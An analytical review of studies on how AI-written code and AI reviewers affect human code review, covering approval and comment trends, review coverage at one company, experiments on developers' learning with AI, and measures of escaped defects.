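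Five studies use projects' own review records, but they differ in what the AI did. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people who reviewed code written by agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted human comments on code with and without signs of AI authorship. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied AI as the reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI both wrote and reviewed code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) sorted review conversations by the AI's role.

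| Study | Role of AI | Records | Period | Evidence about bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Author | 11,429 reviews by 400 open-source reviewers | January–July 2025 | None |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Author | Pull requests in 2,135 open-source repositories | Early 2024, then October 2025–June 2026 | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Reviewer | Monthly activity of 2,591 open-source maintainers | March 2024–February 2026 | None |
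| He and colleagues | Both | 196,212 pull requests at one company | January 2024–April 2026 | Reverts and follow-up fixes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Either, told apart | 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects | 2022–November 2025 | None |

### More approvals for agents' code

Yu and colleagues studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub, and compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews to 42.4%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

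Comparing the whole first half of each person's reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

These percentages are shares of reviews, and one pull request can have several reviews. More than half of the reviews contained only comments, with neither an approval nor a request for a new version. If every pull request ended in exactly one approval, an approval share of 27.9% would mean about 3.6 reviews per pull request, and 42.4% would mean about 2.4. Some of the rise could therefore come from shorter discussions rather than from reviewers accepting more changes.

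To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, the researchers also collected reviews of pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, whereas general leniency would have raised both. However, these are monthly totals, so different reviewers may account for the two trends. Only 26 reviewers had enough data for the researchers to compare how each treated the two kinds of code.

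Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and, with good reason, raised fewer objections. They may have had a growing backlog and approved code when in doubt. Or they may have become habituated and approved by reflex. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as closely as before.

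That argument relies on comments to measure inspection, but better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, however closely people read it. The agents received updates during those seven months, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality.

Some of the researchers' other checks help a little to rule out other explanations. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, so one agent's improvement is unlikely to explain the trend, though all three could have improved at once. The researchers also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers gain experience as time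 passes, and half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think pull requests waited longer in a queue and reviewers then spent less time reading them. That would fit the backlog explanation as well as habituation, but the shorter reading time is a guess because GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer starts to read. Overall, the data fit sensible trust about as well as they fit habituation.

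### Fewer comments on larger changes

Bodkin and colleagues measured how human review has changed in open-source AI projects, as part of a paper mainly about a proposal to require AI developers to explain their work to auditors. In early 2024, before coding agents left any detectable trace in these projects, human reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines of code on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate was 46% of that for pull requests with no sign of AI use and 36% for those with signs of it.

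This looks like a collapse in attention, but much of it comes from the size of the changes. The monthly totals that the researchers publish make it possible to work out the number of comments on an average pull request:

| | Lines per reviewed pull request | Human comments per 1,000 lines | Human comments per reviewed pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
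| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

For code with no sign of AI, comments per pull request fell by 24%, close to the drop Yu and colleagues found in comments per review. The rest of the decline came from a 65% increase in length. Reviewers left about as many comments on AI-written changes as on the others, even though the AI-written changes were longer.

Whether this matters depends on what the extra lines contain. If they are ordinary code with as many bugs per line as before, each reviewer is now finding a smaller share of the bugs, unless a much larger share of their comments identify bugs. But the line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers have good reason to skip.

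The set of projects also changed, with more than twice as many active in spring 2026 as in early 2024. Among the 332 repositories active in every period, the comment rate fell to 52% of its old level for code with no sign of AI and to 36% for code with signs of it, so new projects account for little of the decline. Undetected AI use is a harder problem. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the "no AI detected" group must contain a good deal of AI-written code by now, which could be why the two groups look so alike.

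People still review most pull requests. The share with at least one human review stayed at around 80% where there was no sign of AI, and was about 71% in June 2026 where there were signs of AI. The exception is a group of 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Much of that drop comes from projects that joined the data later. In the repositories active throughout, the share was still 44% in June 2026.

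### A company that moved review to AI

Human review weakened most clearly at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers. Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

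The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The human review figures include silent approvals, in which a person only clicked "approve". The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The number of pull requests tripled, so the next table converts these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate.

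| What people did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | about 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and the company's output outgrew it. Reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read everything as closely as before, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

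Part of the decline also came from the company's decision, towards the end of the period, to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. One would expect the opposite if reviewers had come to trust agents too much. However, by the end of the study period the label covered about 90% of pull requests, and the few without it may have been unusual.

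The researchers looked for signs of damage and found none. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level while total pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. In the week after an AI-written change merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but was also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin. This suggests that the extra bug fixes came more from authors being busy than from faults in the AI-written changes.

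He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, though reverts miss defects that nobody has found yet or that somebody fixed another way. The result would also be consistent with a loss of human vigilance that the AI reviewer made up for. The researchers reported coverage and comments as simple trends, without a comparison company, so the mandate, the coding agents, the AI reviewer and the heavier load could each have contributed.

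### When an AI reviewer arrives

Xu and colleagues sought to isolate the effect of an AI reviewer by comparing people who got one with similar people who didn't. They studied maintainers of Python projects on GitHub, who decide which changes to accept. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. Over the following year, 689 of the maintainers in the study began to get its help and 1,902 did not.

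The researchers used difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a maintainer reviewed 10 pull requests a month before adopting the AI reviewer and 14 afterwards, while maintainers without it went from 10 to 12 over the same months. The researchers would subtract the second change from the first and attribute the remaining increase of two to the AI reviewer, since the other two would have come anyway from whatever was affecting everybody. Because maintainers adopted the tool at different times, the researchers compared each month's new adopters only with maintainers who had not adopted it yet, and averaged the results.

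The method gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI review. They might not have, because a maintainer who expects a surge in work has a reason to turn on an AI reviewer, and the effects of that surge would then look like effects of the reviewer.

By this method, the AI reviewer increased the number of pull requests a maintainer reviewed by about 10% and the number of review comments per pull request by about 14%. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that human review did not weaken among adopters.

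Because maintainers did nothing in some months, the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. The 14% is therefore an increase in "comments plus one", and the 10% is an increase in "pull requests plus one". At typical values in their data, these are about 0.3 more comments per pull request and about a quarter of a pull request more per month.

The count may also include comments by Copilot itself. The researchers define the measure as the number of review comments for each pull request that a maintainer checked, and they don't say that they excluded Copilot's. If they didn't, the count would rise as soon as the tool started working, even if people wrote no more comments than before. Three Copilot comments on every tenth pull request would be enough to produce the whole increase. The increase in pull requests reviewed doesn't have this problem, but it indicates workload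 rather than how carefully anyone read them.

If people did write the comments, the result would be quite reassuring. Pull requests by human authors also had 14% fewer added lines, and more comments on less code would suggest closer reading. Human authors' pull requests that Copilot had reviewed also merged slightly faster than those it hadn't. Maintainers may have had less left to fix by the time they looked, or they may have approved these changes with little scrutiny. The records are consistent with both explanations.

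Zhong and colleagues found that between 85% and 87% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Developers may still have acted on some of these comments, because they can fix the code without replying. When the AI was reviewing human code, about a quarter of its opening comments led directly to a related change that was still there at the merge. Roughly 60% led to neither a reply nor a lasting change.

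Developers were also selective about the code that AI reviewers suggested. They adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The researchers read 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received replies. In 29% of these cases the suggestion was wrong, in 24% the developer fixed the problem another way, and in 16% the change was unnecessary.

This is mildly good news about one form of automation bias. These developers seem to have checked the AI's suggestions before accepting them, unlike the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The data provide no evidence about the other form, assuming code is fine because the AI flagged nothing, since they include only conversations and a bug the AI didn't mention doesn't start one.

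One result in the same study seems to contradict the idea that scrutiny is fading. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human code. But the count includes the agent's replies, and some of the extra talk was about the agent. In one conversation, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then explained that it couldn't create one. The reviewer wrote many comments to sort this out, without looking any harder for bugs.

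### An earlier fall in discussion

Reviewers commented less after projects adopted an earlier kind of automation, continuous integration, which builds the program and runs its tests on each proposed change. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted one such service, Travis CI, and found that people discussed pull requests less afterwards. A later paper, *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023), summarises the drop as about one review comment per pull request. But contributors kept updating their pull requests about as much as before, so the code was apparently still being corrected. The tests were probably catching some of the problems that reviewers used to point out.

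Automation doesn't always reduce discussion. In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that reviewing stayed steady over the years in projects with frequent builds, but was less steady in projects that rarely built their code. New people were also more likely to join a review after the build had passed, perhaps because they preferred to spend their time on code that worked.

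An AI reviewer that reads the code first could reduce human comments in the same harmless way, by raising the points that people would have raised. But when the AI makes no comment on a file, it is much easier to overestimate what has been checked than when a test passes. A developer can look up which cases a test covers, but can't tell which kinds of bug the AI considered.

### From comments to missed bugs

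The number of comments reviewers make about bugs depends on how many bugs there are, how many the reviewers notice, and how many of those they think are worth mentioning. A count of comments can't separate these factors. In the invented example below, reviewers mention every bug they notice, and in each of the last three rows their comments have fallen by the same 22% that Yu and colleagues observed.

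| | Bugs that reach the reviewer | Share noticed | Comments about bugs | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Better code, same care | 78 | 50% | 39 | 39 |
| Same code, less care | 100 | 39% | 39 | 61 |
| Worse code, much less care | 130 | 30% | 39 | 91 |

The number of missed bugs could have fallen by a fifth or nearly doubled. Even this estimate is too simple, because most review comments aren't about bugs (only 15% were in the Microsoft study). Reviewers could write 22% fewer comments just by no longer mentioning style, which AI reviewers and formatting tools now deal with, and still catch as many bugs as before.

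A team would need to know how many bugs were in the code to choose between the rows. Approval rates have the same weakness, because a reviewer who approves 42% of the time instead of 28% may be missing more bugs or may be reviewing code that has fewer.

Records of coverage are more useful, because they show the most that people can have caught. If no human looked at a change, the residual detection rate for that change is zero. At the company in He's study, people commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39% before the mandate. Unless reviewers were raising bugs in chat or in person, they can't have caught any in the other 79%, where the only protection came from the AI reviewer, the tests and the authors. Coverage doesn't measure how many bugs people caught in the changes they did review, but if it has dropped a long way, a team can tell without an experiment that it now depends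 more on its AI reviewer.

No record of ordinary work can separate inattention from a loss of skill. A developer who skims a change and misses a race condition leaves the same record, an approval without comments, as one who reads the change twice and no longer recognises the problem.

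## Do developers lose the skill of finding bugs?

Nobody appears to have tested how well experienced developers review code unaided, both before and after a long period of using AI. Related experiments have found that people who let AI write their code learn less from the work, so newcomers may never acquire the skill of finding bugs, whether or not experienced developers are losing it. Developers may also be getting worse at some parts of reviewing and better at others. A few weeks of practice might restore a rusty skill, but someone who never learned to diagnose a race condition needs teaching. A reviewer who has become worse at finding bugs but better at judging design may need neither, provided the AI catches the bugs they now miss.

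### Experienced developers

Many developers worry about losing their skills. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but it notes that such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability.

Recent reviews have found little other evidence. Margondai and colleagues say the evidence on software engineers is limited to self-reports and industry activity data. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies of lost skill: a survey of office workers, a survey of students and an experiment on learning. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned the same 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart. A study of skill decay would need a similar schedule, but they collected opinions instead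 of testing the engineers, and they have not reported the answers about skill.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how much skill they have lost, and often play down the loss.

Research on other tools doesn't settle whether developers lose the skill of finding bugs. Pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill but navigated badly with the automation off, and Norwegian doctors found about as many polyps after giving up AI as before. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They hypothesize that AI may have a different effect because it can also work out how to solve the problem, which a calculator leaves to the student.

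### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on learning with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. All participants then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

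The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Debugging is probably the quiz skill closest to what a reviewer needs when the AI has missed a bug.

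More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. The AI users averaged lower scores at every level of experience, so experienced developers can evidently also fail to learn something new when AI does the work.

The AI users differed greatly among themselves. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

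| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
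| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The people in the top row used the assistant in the way most like relying on an AI reviewer, and they learned the least. They were also the slowest, so they may have been struggling from the start.

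### Repairing code after the AI is gone

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether beginners could repair a program that AI had helped them build. The 78 participants were students and recent bootcamp graduates who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an app for choosing university courses.

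A third of the participants worked without AI, and a third used it freely. The rest formed the scaffolded group, whose editor blocked AI-written code until they explained in their own words how it worked. A second AI model graded each explanation and replied to shallow ones with questions that hinted at what was missing.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a bug into everyone's app. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course seemed to have been added but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

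| Group | Score of the finished app | Average building time | Failed to fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 minutes | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48 minutes | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| Scaffolded AI | 89.1% | 65 minutes | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

The two AI groups built apps of similar quality, so a manager who looked only at the apps could not have known that one group could rarely repair them. The six people who used AI freely and still fixed the bug had asked it for explanations about four times each on average, while those who failed had asked for almost none. Shen and Tamkin saw much the same pattern.

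Participants may have learned more from the scaffolding about this bug than about debugging in general. Each time the editor blocked some code, it displayed a question about how that code handled "state updates" (changes to what the app remembers), and the bug was in a state update. Of the scaffolded participants who fixed it, 64% said the explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. They had also spent 16 minutes longer on their apps than the people who used AI freely. The group without AI is harder to compare because its members had met only 42% of the requirements on average, so they probably had less code to search.

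### Weaker learning is not decay

To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to establish that people had it and then measure it again after a period with little practice. Shen and Tamkin chose people who had never used Trio, and Sankaranarayanan chose people who were new to React, so neither group had the relevant skill to lose. Both experiments compared different ways of learning and tested people straight after a single session. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the results may not apply to experienced programmers. Both experiments gave people an AI that wrote code, so neither tested what happens to someone who reviews code after an AI reviewer has checked it.

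*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limits. In its experiment, people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had that help, but the people who found the puzzles hardest may have asked for the most help.

AI can also encourage developers to try new languages and tools. When Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks, open-source developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). But developers can use a language without understanding it. One developer quoted in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* built a project with unfamiliar tools and couldn't check the code, only that the project worked.

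Newcomers may also be learning less from senior colleagues. Nearly all of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things, and asked them only about matters such as project conventions and architecture. Most said that they learned less deeply through AI than by reading and trial and error. Developers have also learned from code review, but in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said that reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed.

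### Skill that moves elsewhere

Most developers in the same survey said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. In Vella and Blincoe's second questionnaire, 82% of engineers said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the questionnaire's six tasks that took slightly more time on average. Over the six months, the balance of work shifted from creating code towards checking it, although no single task changed significantly.

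These developers are getting more practice at reviewing, but perhaps of a different kind. Someone who now asks whether a change should exist at all may miss a loop that stops one step too early. A test of such bugs would show a loss of skill, even though the same developer might have become better at judging design. A team needs to test both skills to tell whether developers have gained one while losing the other, or have only lost skill.

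### Practitioners' opposing views

The programmers whose posts Agarwal and colleagues analysed disagree about how AI affects reviewers. Some say it makes reviewers better, because reading agents' code trains them to spot subtle bugs, or because AI review catches routine problems and lets them concentrate on architecture.

Others say that AI deprives reviewers of practice in both coding and close reading. A reviewer who skims never clearly understands how the system works, so the next change is harder to check. Reviewers also get shallower comments on the code they still write, so they learn less from their colleagues.

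The two sides partly mean different things by "skill". When Agarwal and colleagues propose that AI assistance raises reviewers' skill, they mean that the same person finds more bugs in the same time, as with any better tool. That person could still find fewer once the tool is off. The claim about subtle bugs concerns a reviewer's own ability, but it assumes close reading, which the pessimists say is disappearing. Both sides could therefore accept that people will keep their skill if they read agents' code closely and lose it if they skim. Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory for others to test.

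Reviewers still have code to practise on. In the GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, over half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to near the rate for human code, about 14%. These figures don't measure how closely people read the code.

### A review test with the AI off

A team could track its reviewers' skill by testing them without AI, perhaps every six months, on old pull requests with known bugs. Reviewers who know they are being tested will presumably try hard, so the results measure skill rather than everyday attention.

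The team needs several versions of the test so that nobody sees the same bug twice. Suppose it prepares forms A, B and C, each with eight faulty pull requests and four sound ones. The sound ones show whether a reviewer is flagging everything. The forms should match in the size of the changes, the kinds of bug, and how many of the bugs are visible in the changed lines. No one should get a change they originally wrote or reviewed.

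One form will still turn out harder than the others. If everyone took an easy form in January and a hard one in July, scores would drop even if the reviewers' skill hadn't changed. The team can avoid this by rotating the forms, so that a third of the reviewers take each form in January and everyone moves on to the next in July.

A single score would hide which ability had changed, so the test should mark three separately:

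| Ability | Example question | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | What does this function return if the list is empty? | Run the code |
| Diagnosis | Is there a bug? If so, which line causes it, and what input sets it off? | Compare with the later fix |
| Judging severity | What would this bug do to users, and should it block the merge? | Compare with what it did, or with a rating that senior engineers agreed beforehand |

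A reviewer who missed the bug can't judge how serious it is, so researchers should collect the diagnosis, reveal the bug to everyone, and only then ask about severity. Participants shouldn't be able to return to earlier questions, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, people scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code elsewhere in the quiz.

Keeping people from using AI during the test is hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. A team could run the test in a supervised room, and could reduce the temptation to cheat by promising not to use the scores in appraisals. Individual scores would be too unreliable for appraisals anyway, because on a test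 with eight bugs, a reviewer who normally catches half will usually find anywhere from two to six.

People also get better at a test by taking it, which can hide a decline. To correct for this, the team can pick half of its reviewers at random to take the test in January, then test everyone in July. With invented diagnosis scores:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in both months | 60% | 58% |
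| Tested for the first time in July | | 52% |

Without the benefit of having taken the test before, the reviewers' score would have fallen by eight points between January and July, from 60% to 52%. Those who took the test twice scored only two points lower in July, which was six points higher than those taking it for the first time. Chance decided who started in January, so the two halves should be about equally good, and the six-point gap is the benefit of having taken the test before. With 20 reviewers in each half, however, a fall of less than about 11 points could be due to chance, so a small team would have to combine several rounds.

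The team should look at how fast newcomers improve. It could compare the scores of this year's junior developers after 12 months on the job with those of last year's at the same stage. A lower score for this year's group would suggest that they are learning less, unless the team had also changed whom it hires.

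## Can escaped defects reveal a decline in vigilance?

Testing reviewers without AI takes up their time, whereas most teams already keep a record of bugs that got past review. The number of these escaped defects depends on how many bugs developers write and how many the AI reviewer catches, as well as on human vigilance, so it can fall while human reviewers become much less careful. A team can learn more about vigilance by examining each escaped defect and asking whether a careful reader would have caught it than by counting them.

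### What teams count

An escaped defect passes every check and is found only after merge or release. Teams usually report escapes per pull request, per thousand lines or per month, and many also track one of the related measures below. The definitions of change fail rate and rework rate come from *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey report by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud.

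| Measure | Definition | Weakness as a sign of vigilance |
|---|---|---|
| Defect removal efficiency | Defects found before release, as a share of all known defects | Looks too high while some defects remain unknown |
| Revert rate | Share of changes that a later change undoes | Misses bugs that people fix in another way |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments (releases to users) that need immediate intervention | Misses bugs that aren't urgent |
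| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to an incident | Misses bugs that cause no incident |
| Incident rate | Failures in running software, per month or per change | Includes failures with other causes, such as faulty hardware |

Defect removal efficiency is the oldest of these measures. In 1976, Fagan judged his inspections partly by the percentage of all defects they found, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). The other measures track how well a whole team delivers software. DORA warns that its measures show what is happening but not why.

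### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

To connect an escaped defect to a review, a team has to find the change that introduced it. Researchers usually do this with the SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors' initials. The algorithm takes the lines that the bug fix deleted or altered, finds the earlier changes that last modified them, and discards any change made after the bug report.

Suppose a function crashes when a customer's basket is empty, and the fix adds one line that checks for an empty basket. The fix deletes nothing, so the SZZ algorithm has no line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), which tested the method on the Linux kernel, describes this problem and another that arises when the fix and the original mistake are in different files. The first problem matters a great deal for measuring vigilance, because a missing check is the sort of bug a reviewer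 can overlook.

The algorithm's error rate is also hard to know. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, built a test set from fixes in which developers had named the change that caused the bug. A team can build a similar set by asking whoever fixes a bug to record which change caused it.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) applied a modified version of the algorithm to Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. When a fix added a block of code, they traced the lines just before and after it, and they checked all the results by hand. They linked 239 escaped security defects to 374 earlier changes, so one defect can have several sources, and several reviewers may have had a chance to catch it.

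Bugs also take time to surface. If a team adopted AI review in September and counts its escaped defects in December, the changes merged since then will look cleaner partly because users have had less time to find their bugs. The team can correct for this by counting only bugs found within a fixed time after each change was merged, such as 90 days.

Some bugs may stay hidden much longer. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the analytics company GitClear found 47% more "error masking" in 2026 than in its base year. Error-masking code catches an error and carries on without dealing with the cause. A program with a lot of this code may crash less often and so generate fewer bug reports, even if it gives users wrong results.

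### Fewer escapes with less careful reviewers

If *D* is the number of defects that authors introduce, the joint-detection formula gives the number that escape:

escaped defects = *D* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

As before, *a* is the AI's detection rate and *h* is the residual detection rate. In the invented examples below, only review can catch a bug before it reaches users.

| | Defects introduced | *a* | *h* | Escaped | Defect removal efficiency |
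|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 50% |
| Good AI reviewer, careless humans | 30 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 73% |
| Good AI reviewer, careful humans | 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 85% |
| Weaker AI reviewer, careful humans | 40 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 70% |

Between the first row and the second, human detection falls fivefold and authors write 50% more bugs, yet escaped defects fall from 10 to about 8. If the team also merged twice as many pull requests, escaped defects per pull request would fall by about 60%. In the last row, the record of escaped defects gets worse even though reviewers are as careful as at the start.

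A team can do better if it records who found each bug, because it can then calculate defect removal efficiency for the human stage alone, which equals *h*. This is the number of bugs that humans caught after the AI missed them, divided by that number plus the number that escaped. In the second row, the AI catches 21 of the 30 bugs, humans catch 0.9 of the remaining 9, and 8.1 escape, so the result is 0.9 ÷ 9 = 0.1.

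The calculation depends on an accurate count of escapes. If only half of them have been found, the result is 0.67 before AI (10 ÷ 15) and 0.18 afterwards (0.9 ÷ 4.95). Both figures are too high, but the fall is still obvious. A smaller fall could easily go unnoticed if the share of escapes found differed between the two periods. The bugs that the AI misses may also be harder to find, which would lower *h* even if reviewers were just as careful.

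### Early reports on Copilot

People began to look for a decline in code quality soon after GitHub released Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Some of the earliest warnings came from companies that sell tools for measuring software teams and so have an interest in finding problems. Harding (2024), of GitClear, analysed 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. "Churn", the share of lines that someone reverts or updates within two weeks, was on course to be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021.

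Later figures in GitClear's *AI Research Background* show copied and pasted code rising from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. Moved code, a sign that developers are reorganising existing code, fell from 25% to under 10%. Duplicated code is a risk because someone may later fix a bug in one copy and forget the other. But neither duplication nor churn is a count of bugs, and much besides AI changed over the years these trends cover.

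Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't has a different problem, because the two groups may differ in more than their AI use. GitClear reported in January 2026 that heavy AI users had nine times as much churn as non-users, but also wrote 4 to 10 times as much code that lasted. GitClear attributes the productivity gap to the kind of developer who uses AI most.

*Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, by Uplevel, another analytics company, did count bugs. It compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 similar developers who did not, using data from early 2023 and early 2024. The bug rate rose by 41% among those with access, while they completed about as many pull requests as before. Uplevel didn't know which of them had used Copilot, and it describes the results as observational, not causal.

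It is also unclear where people found these bugs. IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024) lists "bugs detected during review" among Uplevel's measures, but then cites an Uplevel analyst as saying that the 41% covers only bugs caught in production. The difference is crucial for measuring vigilance because a bug found in review was caught by the reviewer rather than escaping to production.

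GitHub, which sells Copilot, reached the opposite conclusion from a randomised trial with 202 developers. It said code written with Copilot was more functional, more readable and more likely to win approval (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Copilot Research Claims Code Quality Gains in Addition to Productivity*, 2024). *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, reports that the gains in readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness were between 2% and 4%. All of this research concerned AI that writes code, so it can't show how an AI reviewer affects the people who review alongside it.

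### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

DORA's surveys have linked AI to less stable software for several years. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 3.4% rise in code quality, as Farrag reports. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were less stable. These figures are based on what respondents remember and believe about their teams.

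Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers instead. Faros, which also sells engineering analytics, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 28.7%. (Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, repeats the first figure as a rise "from 9% to 54%", but 9% was the increase in an earlier Faros report.)

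The average pull request also grew by 51.3%. If both averages cover the same teams, bugs per changed line fell by about 15% (1.287 ÷ 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Faros says it has not yet examined whether the rise in bugs persists after adjusting for size.

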